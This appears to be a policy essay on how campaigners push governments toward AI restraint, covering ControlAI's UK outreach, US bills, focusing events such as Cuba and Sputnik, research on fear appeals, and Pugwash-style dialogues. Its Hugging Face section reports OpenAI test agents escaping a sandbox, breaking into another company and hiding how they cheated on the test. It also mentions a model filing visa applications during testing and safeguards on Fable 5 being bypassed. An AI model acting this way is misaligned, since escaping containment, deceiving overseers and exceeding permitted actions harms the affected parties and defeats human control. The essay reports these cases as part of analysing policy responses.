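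In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment that would let a minister shut down data centres in an AI emergency. On 8 September he introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the bill would ban the development of superintelligence, with fines or prison for offenders, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government did not consider a ban the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

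Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed an American ban. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that their bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Pinsent Masons had already judged such a bill unlikely to get far against the Trump administration and the Republican majority then in Congress.

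### How good are these results?

lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, compared the British campaign with eight others. lgonza and a co-author picked well-known campaigns that differed in size, method and political setting. They estimated how many politicians each had recruited, how fast and with how many staff, and which of six advantages it had at the start, such as founders with political connections or existing public concern. ControlAI was among the fastest, they concluded, and the only one to start with none of the six.

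Two of the eight campaigns recruited voters or local councillors, and two others built networks of parliamentarians over 15 and 40 years. The other four are more like ControlAI. The last column of the table below shows each campaign's yearly recruits divided by lgonza's estimate of its parliamentary staff.

| Campaign | Recruits | Time | Per year | Parliamentary staff | Per year per staff member |
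|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, AI regulation | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| People's Pledge, EU referendum | 87 MPs | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Zero Hour, climate and nature bill | 246 parliamentarians | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask, climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate targets | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |

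ControlAI's speed in gathering signatures looks less unusual on closer inspection. lgonza counts from December 2024, but García Martínez writes that ControlAI was asking parliamentarians to sign from September. Counting from then gives 125 signatures in 20 months, or 75 a year. Fewer than 50 of ControlAI's signatories are MPs, while the People's Pledge recruited only MPs. Zero Hour may also have been more efficient than ControlAI, depending on whether one or two people worked on Parliament.

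On the other hand, the comparison is demanding in some respects, because all eight campaigns were relatively successful. Many of the Big Ask's 412 MPs only added their names to a parliamentary motion, which is an easier request than a public statement about extinction. But a sample of successes cannot show how often campaigns that start well go on to fail. lgonza and the co-author also disclose close ties to the campaign. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff helped to found, they got their figures for ControlAI from ControlAI, and its staff commented on the draft.

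It is also unclear how many signatories would have changed their minds anyway. García Martínez herself credits sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI with making politicians more interested. Politicians who agree to a meeting are probably more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so a success rate of one in two is weak evidence of how Parliament as a whole would respond. ControlAI could have learned more by choosing at random which politicians to approach first, then comparing their public statements with those of politicians it had not yet approached.

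lgonza accepts that signatures are not policy. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the referendum on leaving the European Union. Both also had far more public support behind them. ControlAI had secured two debates and an amendment by the time of the comparison. None of the nine campaigns has persuaded a great power to hold back a technology it thought it needed to compete.

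ControlAI has also had little access to the people who decide British policy. Its staff briefed the prime minister's office, but most of its meetings were with backbenchers and peers. Official records show that from late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers had at least 530 meetings on AI with the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. lgonza says that meeting a minister doesn't prove influence, but the campaign was mostly talking to people who could only ask the government for a law.

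### Reaching Trump and Congress

Other campaigners are trying to influence Trump himself. Rufo Guerreschi's Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is named after the 1946 American proposal to put nuclear technology under international control. Guerreschi believes a dozen people could persuade Trump to lead an AI treaty with Xi. His targets include Vice-President JD Vance, Sam Altman, the investor Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. The coalition has written a memo of more than 350 pages on how to approach them, with profiles based on over 500 articles and videos. It wants them to present the treaty to Trump as "The Deal of the Century", a legacy worth 100 Nobel Peace Prizes.

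On paper the plan follows the method closely, since it identifies a decision-maker, messengers he might trust and an appeal to his ambitions. Guerreschi's main finding is that most of the people he has profiled are privately uneasy about an unconstrained race, but articles and videos are a poor guide to private views. The coalition, which had volunteer staff and $60,000 in total funding, toured the United States in October 2025 and planned a visit to Washington for February 2026. Guerreschi was still asking his readers for introductions to people around Trump, so access was evidently a problem. He names no adviser who has proposed the treaty to the president.

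Sympathetic people near Trump may not be enough to persuade him. Bannon signed the public call for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, and almost a year later Trump was still dismissing the need for guardrails. His officials do not lack information. Michael Kratsios, his technology adviser, received a briefing when OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that one of its agents had escaped a security test, according to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Miotti's theory that ignorance is the main obstacle fits backbenchers who have never heard of superintelligence better than it fits the White House.

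The original Baruch Plan had a president's support and still failed. The Soviet government refused it because it would have had to accept inspections and give up its veto over punishments while the United States kept its bombs until the system was working. A treaty that won Trump over by making American leadership permanent could fail in Beijing for a similar reason.

Members of Congress have been easier to alarm. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that after a hearing on competition with China, Republican representative Dusty Johnson suspected the testimony had "scared the hell out of" many on the committee. According to an article on Rep. Dave Min's website, Republican Eric Burlison praised the industry at a House roundtable with AI executives and academics, while Democrat Maxwell Frost feared disaster but doubted that Congress would pass even common-sense rules. Frost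 already had the belief and the preference that campaigners try to create, but he did not expect them to lead to a decision by Congress.

### Company leaders as messengers

Campaigners rely heavily on statements by the people who build AI. ControlAI's British statement cites the heads of AI companies in its first sentence, and Lord Hunt quoted a warning from Dario Amodei when discussing the risks. He and Lady Foster mentioned that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. Such warnings are persuasive because businesses seldom call their own products dangerous, and because these leaders see new systems before anyone else. Their companies also have more access to government than campaigners do. Google and DeepMind together had 37 meetings on AI at Britain's technology ministry in the period lgonza studied, compared with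 28 for everyone outside the industry.

In September 2026 company leaders spoke to the United Nations Security Council and, Barrett reported, urged the UN to act. Their audience included the United States and China, each of which can veto the council's resolutions. But the council's ambassadors take instructions from their governments, so a speech can put a warning on record without reaching the person who needs to be persuaded.

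These messengers have a financial conflict of interest. An executive who describes his product as powerful enough to threaten humanity may also be impressing investors, and strict rules can hurt small competitors more than a large company with many lawyers. The industry also sends politicians the opposite message. García Martínez cites reports that technology companies and investors were raising up to $200 million for the 2026 midterm elections to unseat politicians they thought insufficiently supportive of AI. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, though not all worked on AI.

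Hassabis's offer to pause if everyone else does is hard to interpret. It could come from someone who sincerely wants to stop but fears being overtaken, or from someone who expects no agreement and wants to look responsible. The offer requires nothing of him until others accept. Actions that require a company to give something up are better evidence of sincerity, such as slowing its own work, admitting outside inspectors or supporting a law that would bind it.

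A warning can serve a company's interests and still be correct, so it makes sense to look for people who give the same warning and gain nothing by it. The usual example is Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks of AI, and several peers cited him. But independence does not guarantee success, as Churchill treated Bohr as a security risk even though Bohr had no commercial interest.

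### When a converted leader is not enough

Sceptics of this route point out that politicians do not stay in office long. ControlAI had briefed the British prime minister's office by May 2026, and by the end of July there was a new prime minister. The change may have helped in this case, since the new prime minister appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet. But the Conservative Environment Network, one of the eight campaigns in lgonza's comparison, shrank from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the Conservatives lost the 2024 election. ControlAI has support from several parties, which offers some protection against such losses.

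A decision can also outlast the person who made it if officials carry it out quickly and legislators make it binding. By the time Nixon resigned in August 1974, the army had destroyed its stocks of germ weapons and part of its main biological laboratory had become a cancer research centre, so his successor had little left to reverse. The Senate approved the Biological Weapons Convention that December.

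Other officials can overrule or wear down a leader who stays in office. Nixon could disregard the Joint Chiefs because the biological weapons programme was small and his defence secretary supported him. AI is far more important to the American economy and armed forces, so a president who wanted to limit it would need the support of Congress, several departments and probably the largest companies. Advocates therefore have reason to brief officials and legislators as well as the president, even though few of them can decide anything alone.

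The most serious danger is that a leader will believe the warning and decide to race. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning Roosevelt that Germany might be working towards an atomic bomb. Alexander Sachs, an economist whom Roosevelt trusted, delivered it in person. The letter appealed to the president's concern for national security and proposed specific steps, including faster research. Roosevelt set up a committee, whose work eventually led to the bomb that Bohr later wanted to bring under international control. Leo Szilard, the physicist behind the letter, spent part of 1945 trying to prevent the bomb's use against Japan.

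Something similar can happen with warnings about superintelligence. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads ControlAI's push to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat. She told Ahmed that success would also include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. The two aims are compatible if Britain invests only in safer systems, but a minister who hears both may fund AI capabilities and forget the warning about superintelligence.

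Campaigners try to prevent this by arguing that no country could control a superintelligence it built. Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that superintelligence would threaten its makers' own country as much as any other. This argument does not persuade everyone. In the January debate, Lord Markham, speaking for the Conservatives, agreed that some experts' estimates of a 10 per cent risk were "pretty significant". But he said that if superintelligence is so powerful, the winner probably takes all, and that he would worry even more if North Korea or al-Qaeda built it first, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament.

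Lord Hunt had asked for an international moratorium, but Markham objected to a one-sided one. Markham assumed that others would cheat because superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear programme. He already accepted the danger, so a longer account of it would probably not have changed his mind. He would have needed to hear how inspectors could find a secret project and what other countries would do in response.

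## Using crises and AI incidents to move governments

Officials who have ignored a warning for years sometimes act on it within weeks of a disaster. Some advocates of restraint therefore expect a serious AI incident to persuade governments when briefings cannot. Such an incident would be a focusing event, a sudden and visible harm or near miss that pushes an issue onto the political agenda. Focusing events change policy, but they have led to arms build-ups as well as agreements.

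### Why some disasters change policy

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed people who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that three streams run through a government more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix. In the policy stream, specialists draft and revise proposals, often for years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. When the three come together, a policy window opens, usually briefly. Kingdon called the people who use these windows policy entrepreneurs. They put time and reputation into a proposal and wait for a problem to attach it to.

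In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied how Congress responded to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that a disaster's effect depended heavily on who was ready with proposals. An organised group of scientists and engineers pushed for research and safer buildings after earthquakes. No comparable group existed for hurricanes, and Congress mostly discussed relief for the victims. Proposals can also take years to become law. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s but did not pass a comprehensive law until August 1990, 17 months after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska.

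A disaster can change many officials' beliefs at once and weaken the opponents of a decision. But it doesn't determine what those officials will want to do, and people who favour a faster race can use it too. NSC-68, a secret paper that American officials finished in April 1950, called for a large military build-up against the Soviet Union. President Harry Truman hesitated over the cost. In June North Korea invaded the South, and within three years American defence spending had more than tripled.

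### Cuba in 1962 and Sputnik in 1957

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and for 13 days the two countries came close to nuclear war. The following June they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

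The test ban and the direct line between the capitals had both been suggested before the Cuban Missile Crisis. Test-ban talks began in 1958, and in August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a partial ban, which the Soviet Union rejected. The partial ban avoided the dispute over inspectors that had blocked a complete one, because each side could detect tests above ground from a distance. Several people had also suggested the direct line. During the crisis, a letter from Nikita Khrushchev to President John F. Kennedy took about twelve hours to arrive, which gave both leaders a reason to want one.

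The agreements limited less than their reputation suggests. Kennedy won over his military chiefs by promising a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov told an American negotiator that his country would never again be caught in such a weak position, and the Soviet Union built up its missile force through the rest of the decade.

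Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, by contrast helped push the United States to build more missiles. Its launch on 4 October 1957 showed Americans that a Soviet rocket could reach their cities. A month later, a committee that President Dwight Eisenhower had appointed to study civil defence recommended far more missiles, and its secret findings soon leaked. Analysts predicted that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s, and John F. Kennedy campaigned against this "missile gap" in 1960. In 1961, satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful, but Kennedy's administration still went ahead with a force that grew to 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

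Sputnik helped the cause of restraint by leading Eisenhower to bring scientists into the White House, some of whom encouraged him to open the test-ban talks of 1958. Even so, the main response to Sputnik was to build weapons, while the main diplomatic response to the Cuban missile crisis was to negotiate.

First, the Cuban missile crisis made both leaders fear a war that would destroy their own countries. Sputnik made Americans fear falling behind the Soviet Union, which had no reason to share that fear.

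The second is who or what people blamed. Kennedy blamed Khrushchev for the missiles, but some of the most dangerous moments were accidents. On 27 October an American spy plane strayed over Siberia, and Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that Soviet forces could have mistaken it for a bomber. An agreement can reduce the risk of such accidents even if the two sides distrust each other's intentions. By contrast, Americans saw Sputnik only as a hostile power's success.

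The third factor is which remedy is already available when a crisis hits. After the Cuban missile crisis, diplomats could take up a half-finished test ban treaty in 1963, whereas after Sputnik in 1957, the air force, its contractors and the opposition party all had a plan for more missiles.

The Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986 fits the same pattern. Radioactive fallout crossed borders, nobody had intended the accident, and international officials had published guidelines for reporting such accidents the year before. In September 1986, governments adopted a convention that required prompt notification. Covid-19 also threatened everyone, but Washington and Beijing quarrelled over where the virus came from. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, and without the United States. A few cases cannot prove that these three conditions matter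 most, but advocates can check whether an AI incident meets them.

### The price of calling something a threat to survival

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde described a more deliberate way to use alarm in *Security* (1998). In their account, securitisation begins when someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something the audience values. If the audience accepts this, the government can take steps that ordinary politics would not allow, such as keeping secrets, bypassing the legislature or using force.

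Presenting AI as a security threat appeals to advocates of restraint because ordinary politics has produced few limits on AI. But a government that sees AI this way will probably give the problem to its military and intelligence agencies, whose job is to keep their country ahead of its enemies. These agencies also work in secret, which makes it harder for outsiders to criticise a policy and for rivals to verify it. After the Second World War, Congress put American nuclear weapons under a civilian commission, but the same law imposed such strict secrecy that it ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb. Ole Wæver, who developed the theory of how issues come to be treated as security threats, generally preferred to return them to normal political debate.

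### Mythos and the shift in White House policy

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to cause this kind of alarm in the second Trump administration. Anthropic said it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and limited access to selected partners. The main events followed over three months:

- **20 March 2026:** The White House published a plan for AI legislation that would largely leave companies alone, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*
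- **7 April:** Anthropic announced Mythos. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then head of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with bank executives that month.
- **5 May:** The Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) described.
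- **21 May:** Trump postponed the signing of an executive order at the last minute, after technology executives objected.
- **2 June:** He signed a weaker version.
- **12 June:** The administration barred foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic suspended both for everyone the next day, and the government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month.

There is good evidence that Mythos caused much of this. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the June order to the model. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* does too, and adds that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. The White House order itself, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also supports this, because it deals almost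 entirely with hacking. It creates a clearinghouse for software flaws and a classified test of models' cyber abilities. If the administration had simply become more worried about AI in general, the order would probably have included biological weapons or loss of control.

Other causes contributed. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had championed deregulation as Trump's AI adviser, left that role in late March, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Tech Brew reported that Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took over his duties and seemed more concerned with security. The Week's *AI* cites a view that new regulations abroad also mattered. Sacks's departure may explain why the alarm met less resistance, as Kingdon would expect when the politics stream changes just before a problem appears, but it does not explain why the new policy concentrated on hacking.

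*Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) called the order a fundamental shift, but CSIS thought Mythos had changed the administration's overall approach very little. The text of the order better supports CSIS's view. The order rules out compulsory licensing and invites companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days (down from 90 in a leaked draft) before the companies share them with other partners. Most major developers had already agreed to government testing.

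The government went further than its own order, imposing the ban of 12 June ten days after it. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of a July CNBC article, reported that officials were deciding which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official denied that the government approved releases. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026) described this as a series of interventions without clear rules.

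These measures also show the drawbacks of treating AI as a security issue. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency, which spies on foreign communications, decide which models are powerful enough to be covered. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the ban on foreign users shut out allied countries' security experts. The White House finished its framework for testing models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said the White House had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report to it informally, which raised doubts about the centre's independence.

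Almost all of this restricts who may use a model, and none of it limits how fast American companies build the next one. That makes sense if officials saw Mythos mainly as a weapon the United States should have first and keep from others, much as Americans saw rockets after Sputnik. The model also exposed a weakness the United States shares with China, since both depend on software full of undiscovered flaws. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) used that argument to press for talks on testing, but the domestic response mostly aimed to protect American systems.

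### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Some agents escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that about 700 agents took part and that agents spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on the test. Hugging Face said the intruders had reached a limited set of internal data and some passwords, and had not altered its public models.

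Judging by the earlier cases, this event should have favoured restraint. No foreign government was to blame, and an AI system that escapes its operators could threaten any country. Congress also had proposals to consider. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported on 23 July that Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model. Six other House members proposed compulsory security audits.

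However, the break-in cannot have given Lieu and Moran the idea for their bill, because the draft is dated 13 July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. The two men introduced the bill on 23 July, so the article's headline is wrong. Senator Mark Warner had also proposed government testing before OpenAI's announcement. The Next Web wrote that the bill's timing was no coincidence, which may be true of the date it was introduced. The draft more likely originated in a June episode that the sponsors also cited, when researchers had got round the safeguards on Fable 5 and the government had to use an export law to cut off access. The sponsors then used the July incident to promote the bill, as Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs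 do.

Their bill would apply mostly after something has gone wrong. A model that resists a shutdown, kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage could trigger an order, and a company that defied one would face fines of up to $20 million a day. The bill exempts tests in controlled conditions. The Hugging Face incident began in such a test, so lawyers might argue about when an escaped test stops counting as controlled. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being turned off, and that compulsory monitoring would be more useful than a kill switch.

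The incident did lead to investigations and lawsuits. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reported that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an inquiry in September and called OpenAI's leadership decisions "reckless". He also chaired a hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to attend. That week, a non-profit sued OpenAI to stop its agents from entering other people's computers. OpenAI acknowledged a serious incident but said the lawsuit had no merit. In November, California also sued OpenAI, the *Los Angeles Times* reported.

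At the hearing, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, called recent incidents "our warning shots". Several senators still brought up China. Democrat Gary Peters worried that slowing down would put the United States at a disadvantage, and Republican Joni Ernst said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate unchecked. Detailed evidence of a danger that China had not caused did not change what some of his colleagues expected China to do.

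On 21 September Trump went further, dismissing fears that "AI is going to kill us" and writing, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" (Johnson, 2026, *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*). The same month, the Senate blocked a bill by Republican John Kennedy that would have required companies to include a way for humans to shut down their AI systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, still hoped to pass his own bill before the new Congress met.

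The clearest case of an incident changing federal policy came in October, and the incident was small. A new White House task force on AI told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it at once. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, attributes this to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. Gold's source is a spokesman for the State Department, which handles visas, so the causal claim rests on more than timing. Perhaps it mattered that the incident affected the government directly.

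The September slowdowns at Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to explain. ABC News quotes Altman saying that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". By then the Hugging Face break-in was two months old, an Anthropic researcher had just resigned in protest, and rival executives were making similar promises. The break-in probably contributed, but nobody outside the companies can say how much. These were company decisions, and the federal government did not turn them into limits of its own.

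### Presenting AI as an emergency

Advocates can try to make people feel the danger before an incident happens, and they have relied on three methods.

The plainest argument for restraint is that AI could kill everyone. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 a safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would kill all humans in the next decade at 10 per cent. Numbers like this attract attention, but they are personal judgements, and listeners who later discover that may feel misled.

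Comparisons with nuclear weapons give officials a familiar model of how rivals can agree to limits, but also remind them of the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb first. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Its members evidently drew the opposite lesson from the one that advocates of restraint intend.

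Scenarios describe how a disaster might unfold. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows an American company that automates its own research while China tries to catch up. In one ending the race continues and AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down and keeps control. Vice-President JD Vance said within weeks that he had read it, so a detailed story can reach people who would never read a technical report. It is less clear what he took from it, because the story warns about uncontrolled AI but also has Chinese spies stealing an American model.

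In October 1983, President Ronald Reagan watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. It left him "greatly depressed", he wrote in his diary, but his first reaction was to defend the weapons he already had. He wrote that the country had to do all it could "to have a deterrent". Reagan later signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles, and some historians think the film helped to change his outlook.

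### What experiments show about fear

Most experiments on frightening messages concern health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 248 samples, with 27,372 participants in all. On average, frightening messages shifted people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so a typical person who received one was more persuaded than about 61 per cent of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message also told people that they could do something about the danger, and 0.21 when it did not. This supports pairing a warning with a remedy, although a health remedy such as vaccination is much easier to carry out than a negotiation with China.

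*Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments in which 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against the criticism that talk of extinction distracts from present problems, but people who worry about catastrophe may still want their own country to stay ahead in AI.

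Paul Ingram of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk came closer to testing that choice in a 2023 study of nuclear winter, the global cooling and famine that could follow a nuclear war. He showed 3,000 people, half American and half British, a fictional news report of a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Among those who had first seen graphics explaining nuclear winter, support for nuclear retaliation was 16 per cent lower in the United States and 13 per cent lower in Britain. The graphics described a harm that would also reach the retaliating country, so the result fits the idea that shared vulnerability favours restraint. An AI version would have to convince people that their own country's superintelligence could harm them as much as a rival's, a claim that is more disputed than the effects of nuclear war.

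Fear may also be better at getting people to talk than to act. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested 11 ways to encourage action on climate change among 59,440 people in 63 countries, in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024). Messages that provoked negative emotions increased sharing of climate information the most, by 12.1 per cent. But none of the 11 made people do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees, and several made them do less. A campaign that judges its warnings by how widely they spread could easily overrate their effect on behaviour.

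Dire warnings can also backfire. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found in *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) that dire messages about global warming made some people more sceptical, especially those who believed the world was basically fair. Their two experiments had only 97 and 45 participants, and the much larger analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues found no general tendency for fear to backfire. The risk is probably confined to some audiences, but these may include a president who thinks climate change is a false alarm.

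### False alarms, exaggeration and waiting for harm

People who hear too many false warnings take less notice of true ones. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

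AI developers have already raised at least one apparent false alarm. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the full model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm and may have been sensible given what OpenAI knew, but few people judge a warning by what was known at the time. Critics still bring up GPT-2, which was weak by the standards of later systems, when a company calls a model too dangerous to release.

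A warning that works can look like a false alarm too. Programmers spent years correcting dates in old software before the year 2000, and when little went wrong, many people decided there had never been a problem. If governments slowed AI and no disaster followed, opponents of the slowdown could say there had never been a danger.

Advocates can at least avoid blaming AI for things it did not do. In November 2026 a series of outages hit email, air travel and other services, and some commentators linked them to fears about AI. Giella reports that the director of national intelligence said investigators had found no cyberattack or coordinated foreign operation. A campaigner who had called the outages an AI attack would have lost some trust for no benefit.

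Repeated alarms can also become routine. The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to a problem tends to fade once people realise how much a solution would cost. Coordinated restraint would be expensive, so an incident may produce strong support for action that weakens as soon as officials propose slowing an industry in which millions of people have invested. Reporting rules and emergency powers are cheaper, which may be one reason the US government turned to them first.

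Some advocates quietly hope for an accident that would frighten governments but that the world could recover from. There is nothing wrong with preparing for one. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, for instance, could be useful in a crisis even if no government wants it now. But withholding a safety measure to make an accident more likely would be wrong, because the victims would not have consented. It would also be reckless, because nobody can control how severe the accident is, and a sufficiently capable system might do irreversible harm the first time it escaped.

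Exaggeration is more tempting because it can work. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, later defended the alarming language of NSC-68 by writing that he and his colleagues had made their points "clearer than truth". Kennedy's claims of a missile gap did him no obvious harm. But exaggerating the threat from AI takes away leaders' chance to weigh the real risks and may persuade them to race, even if the advocate believes that AI threatens everyone and that a little exaggeration is justified.

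## Unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts

Track-two dialogues are unofficial talks between experts and former officials of rival states. They are meant to influence both governments at once, whereas briefings and crises mostly change one government's policy at a time. Track 1.5 dialogues also include serving officials in a private capacity, and track-one talks are between governments. Organisers hope the participants will become an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about causes and policy and whom governments consult when they are uncertain.

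### From a private meeting to official policy

Organisers first choose people with access to government, such as a retired minister whose former deputies now run the ministry. They hold the meetings in private, often in a neutral country. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who takes part in one of the American-Chinese dialogues, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments keep "total deniability". Participants can therefore suggest concessions that their government has not offered.

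Participants spend much of the meetings defining terms and working through hypothetical crises, because two delegations can agree that humans should "control" a weapon but mean different things by the word. Afterwards they report what they learned to officials at home. If the talks succeed, both governments adopt the same idea.

Each step should leave different evidence. Participants' careers and their recorded meetings with leaders are evidence of access. Deniable meetings leave few written records, though people may describe them years later. A joint glossary or statement proves that the delegations agreed on something, but not that anyone changed their mind. A researcher can establish that only by comparing a participant's views before and after the talks. Officials' memos, diaries or testimony could show that an idea reached the government. Adoption is the hardest step to prove, because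 a leader who repeats the experts' words may have been persuaded by them or may have taken the words from the same source they did.

### Pugwash and missile defence

The best-known case is the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 with money from the businessman Cyrus Eaton. They brought together leading scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries when Soviet and American scientists had almost no other chance to discuss nuclear policy.

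By the early 1960s some of the Americans were worried about anti-ballistic missiles, which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. If one country built a shield, they argued, the other would build enough missiles to overwhelm it. A shield would also make a crisis more dangerous, because even if it could not stop a full attack, it might stop the few missiles an enemy had left after a first strike. Each side would therefore have a reason to attack first. This reasoning was unfamiliar in Moscow, where the military still planned to strike first if it saw an attack coming.

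The political scientist Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) argued that the Pugwash conferences helped change Soviet policy. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* tested each link in this account and found the strongest evidence for the claim that Soviet scientists were persuaded. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical of the American argument for limiting missile defence. He was more sympathetic later that year, and two Americans who knew him credited informal meetings in between. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for such limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and political leaders noticed the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

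Soviet leaders did change their position on missile defence. In June 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the case against such defences when President Lyndon Johnson and his defence secretary made it to him in person. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each to two defended sites, and in 1974 they cut this to one.

Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave some of them a private hearing, whereas American scientists had to compete with many other groups for access, according to *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023). Persuading a few well-connected people could therefore achieve more in Moscow than in Washington.

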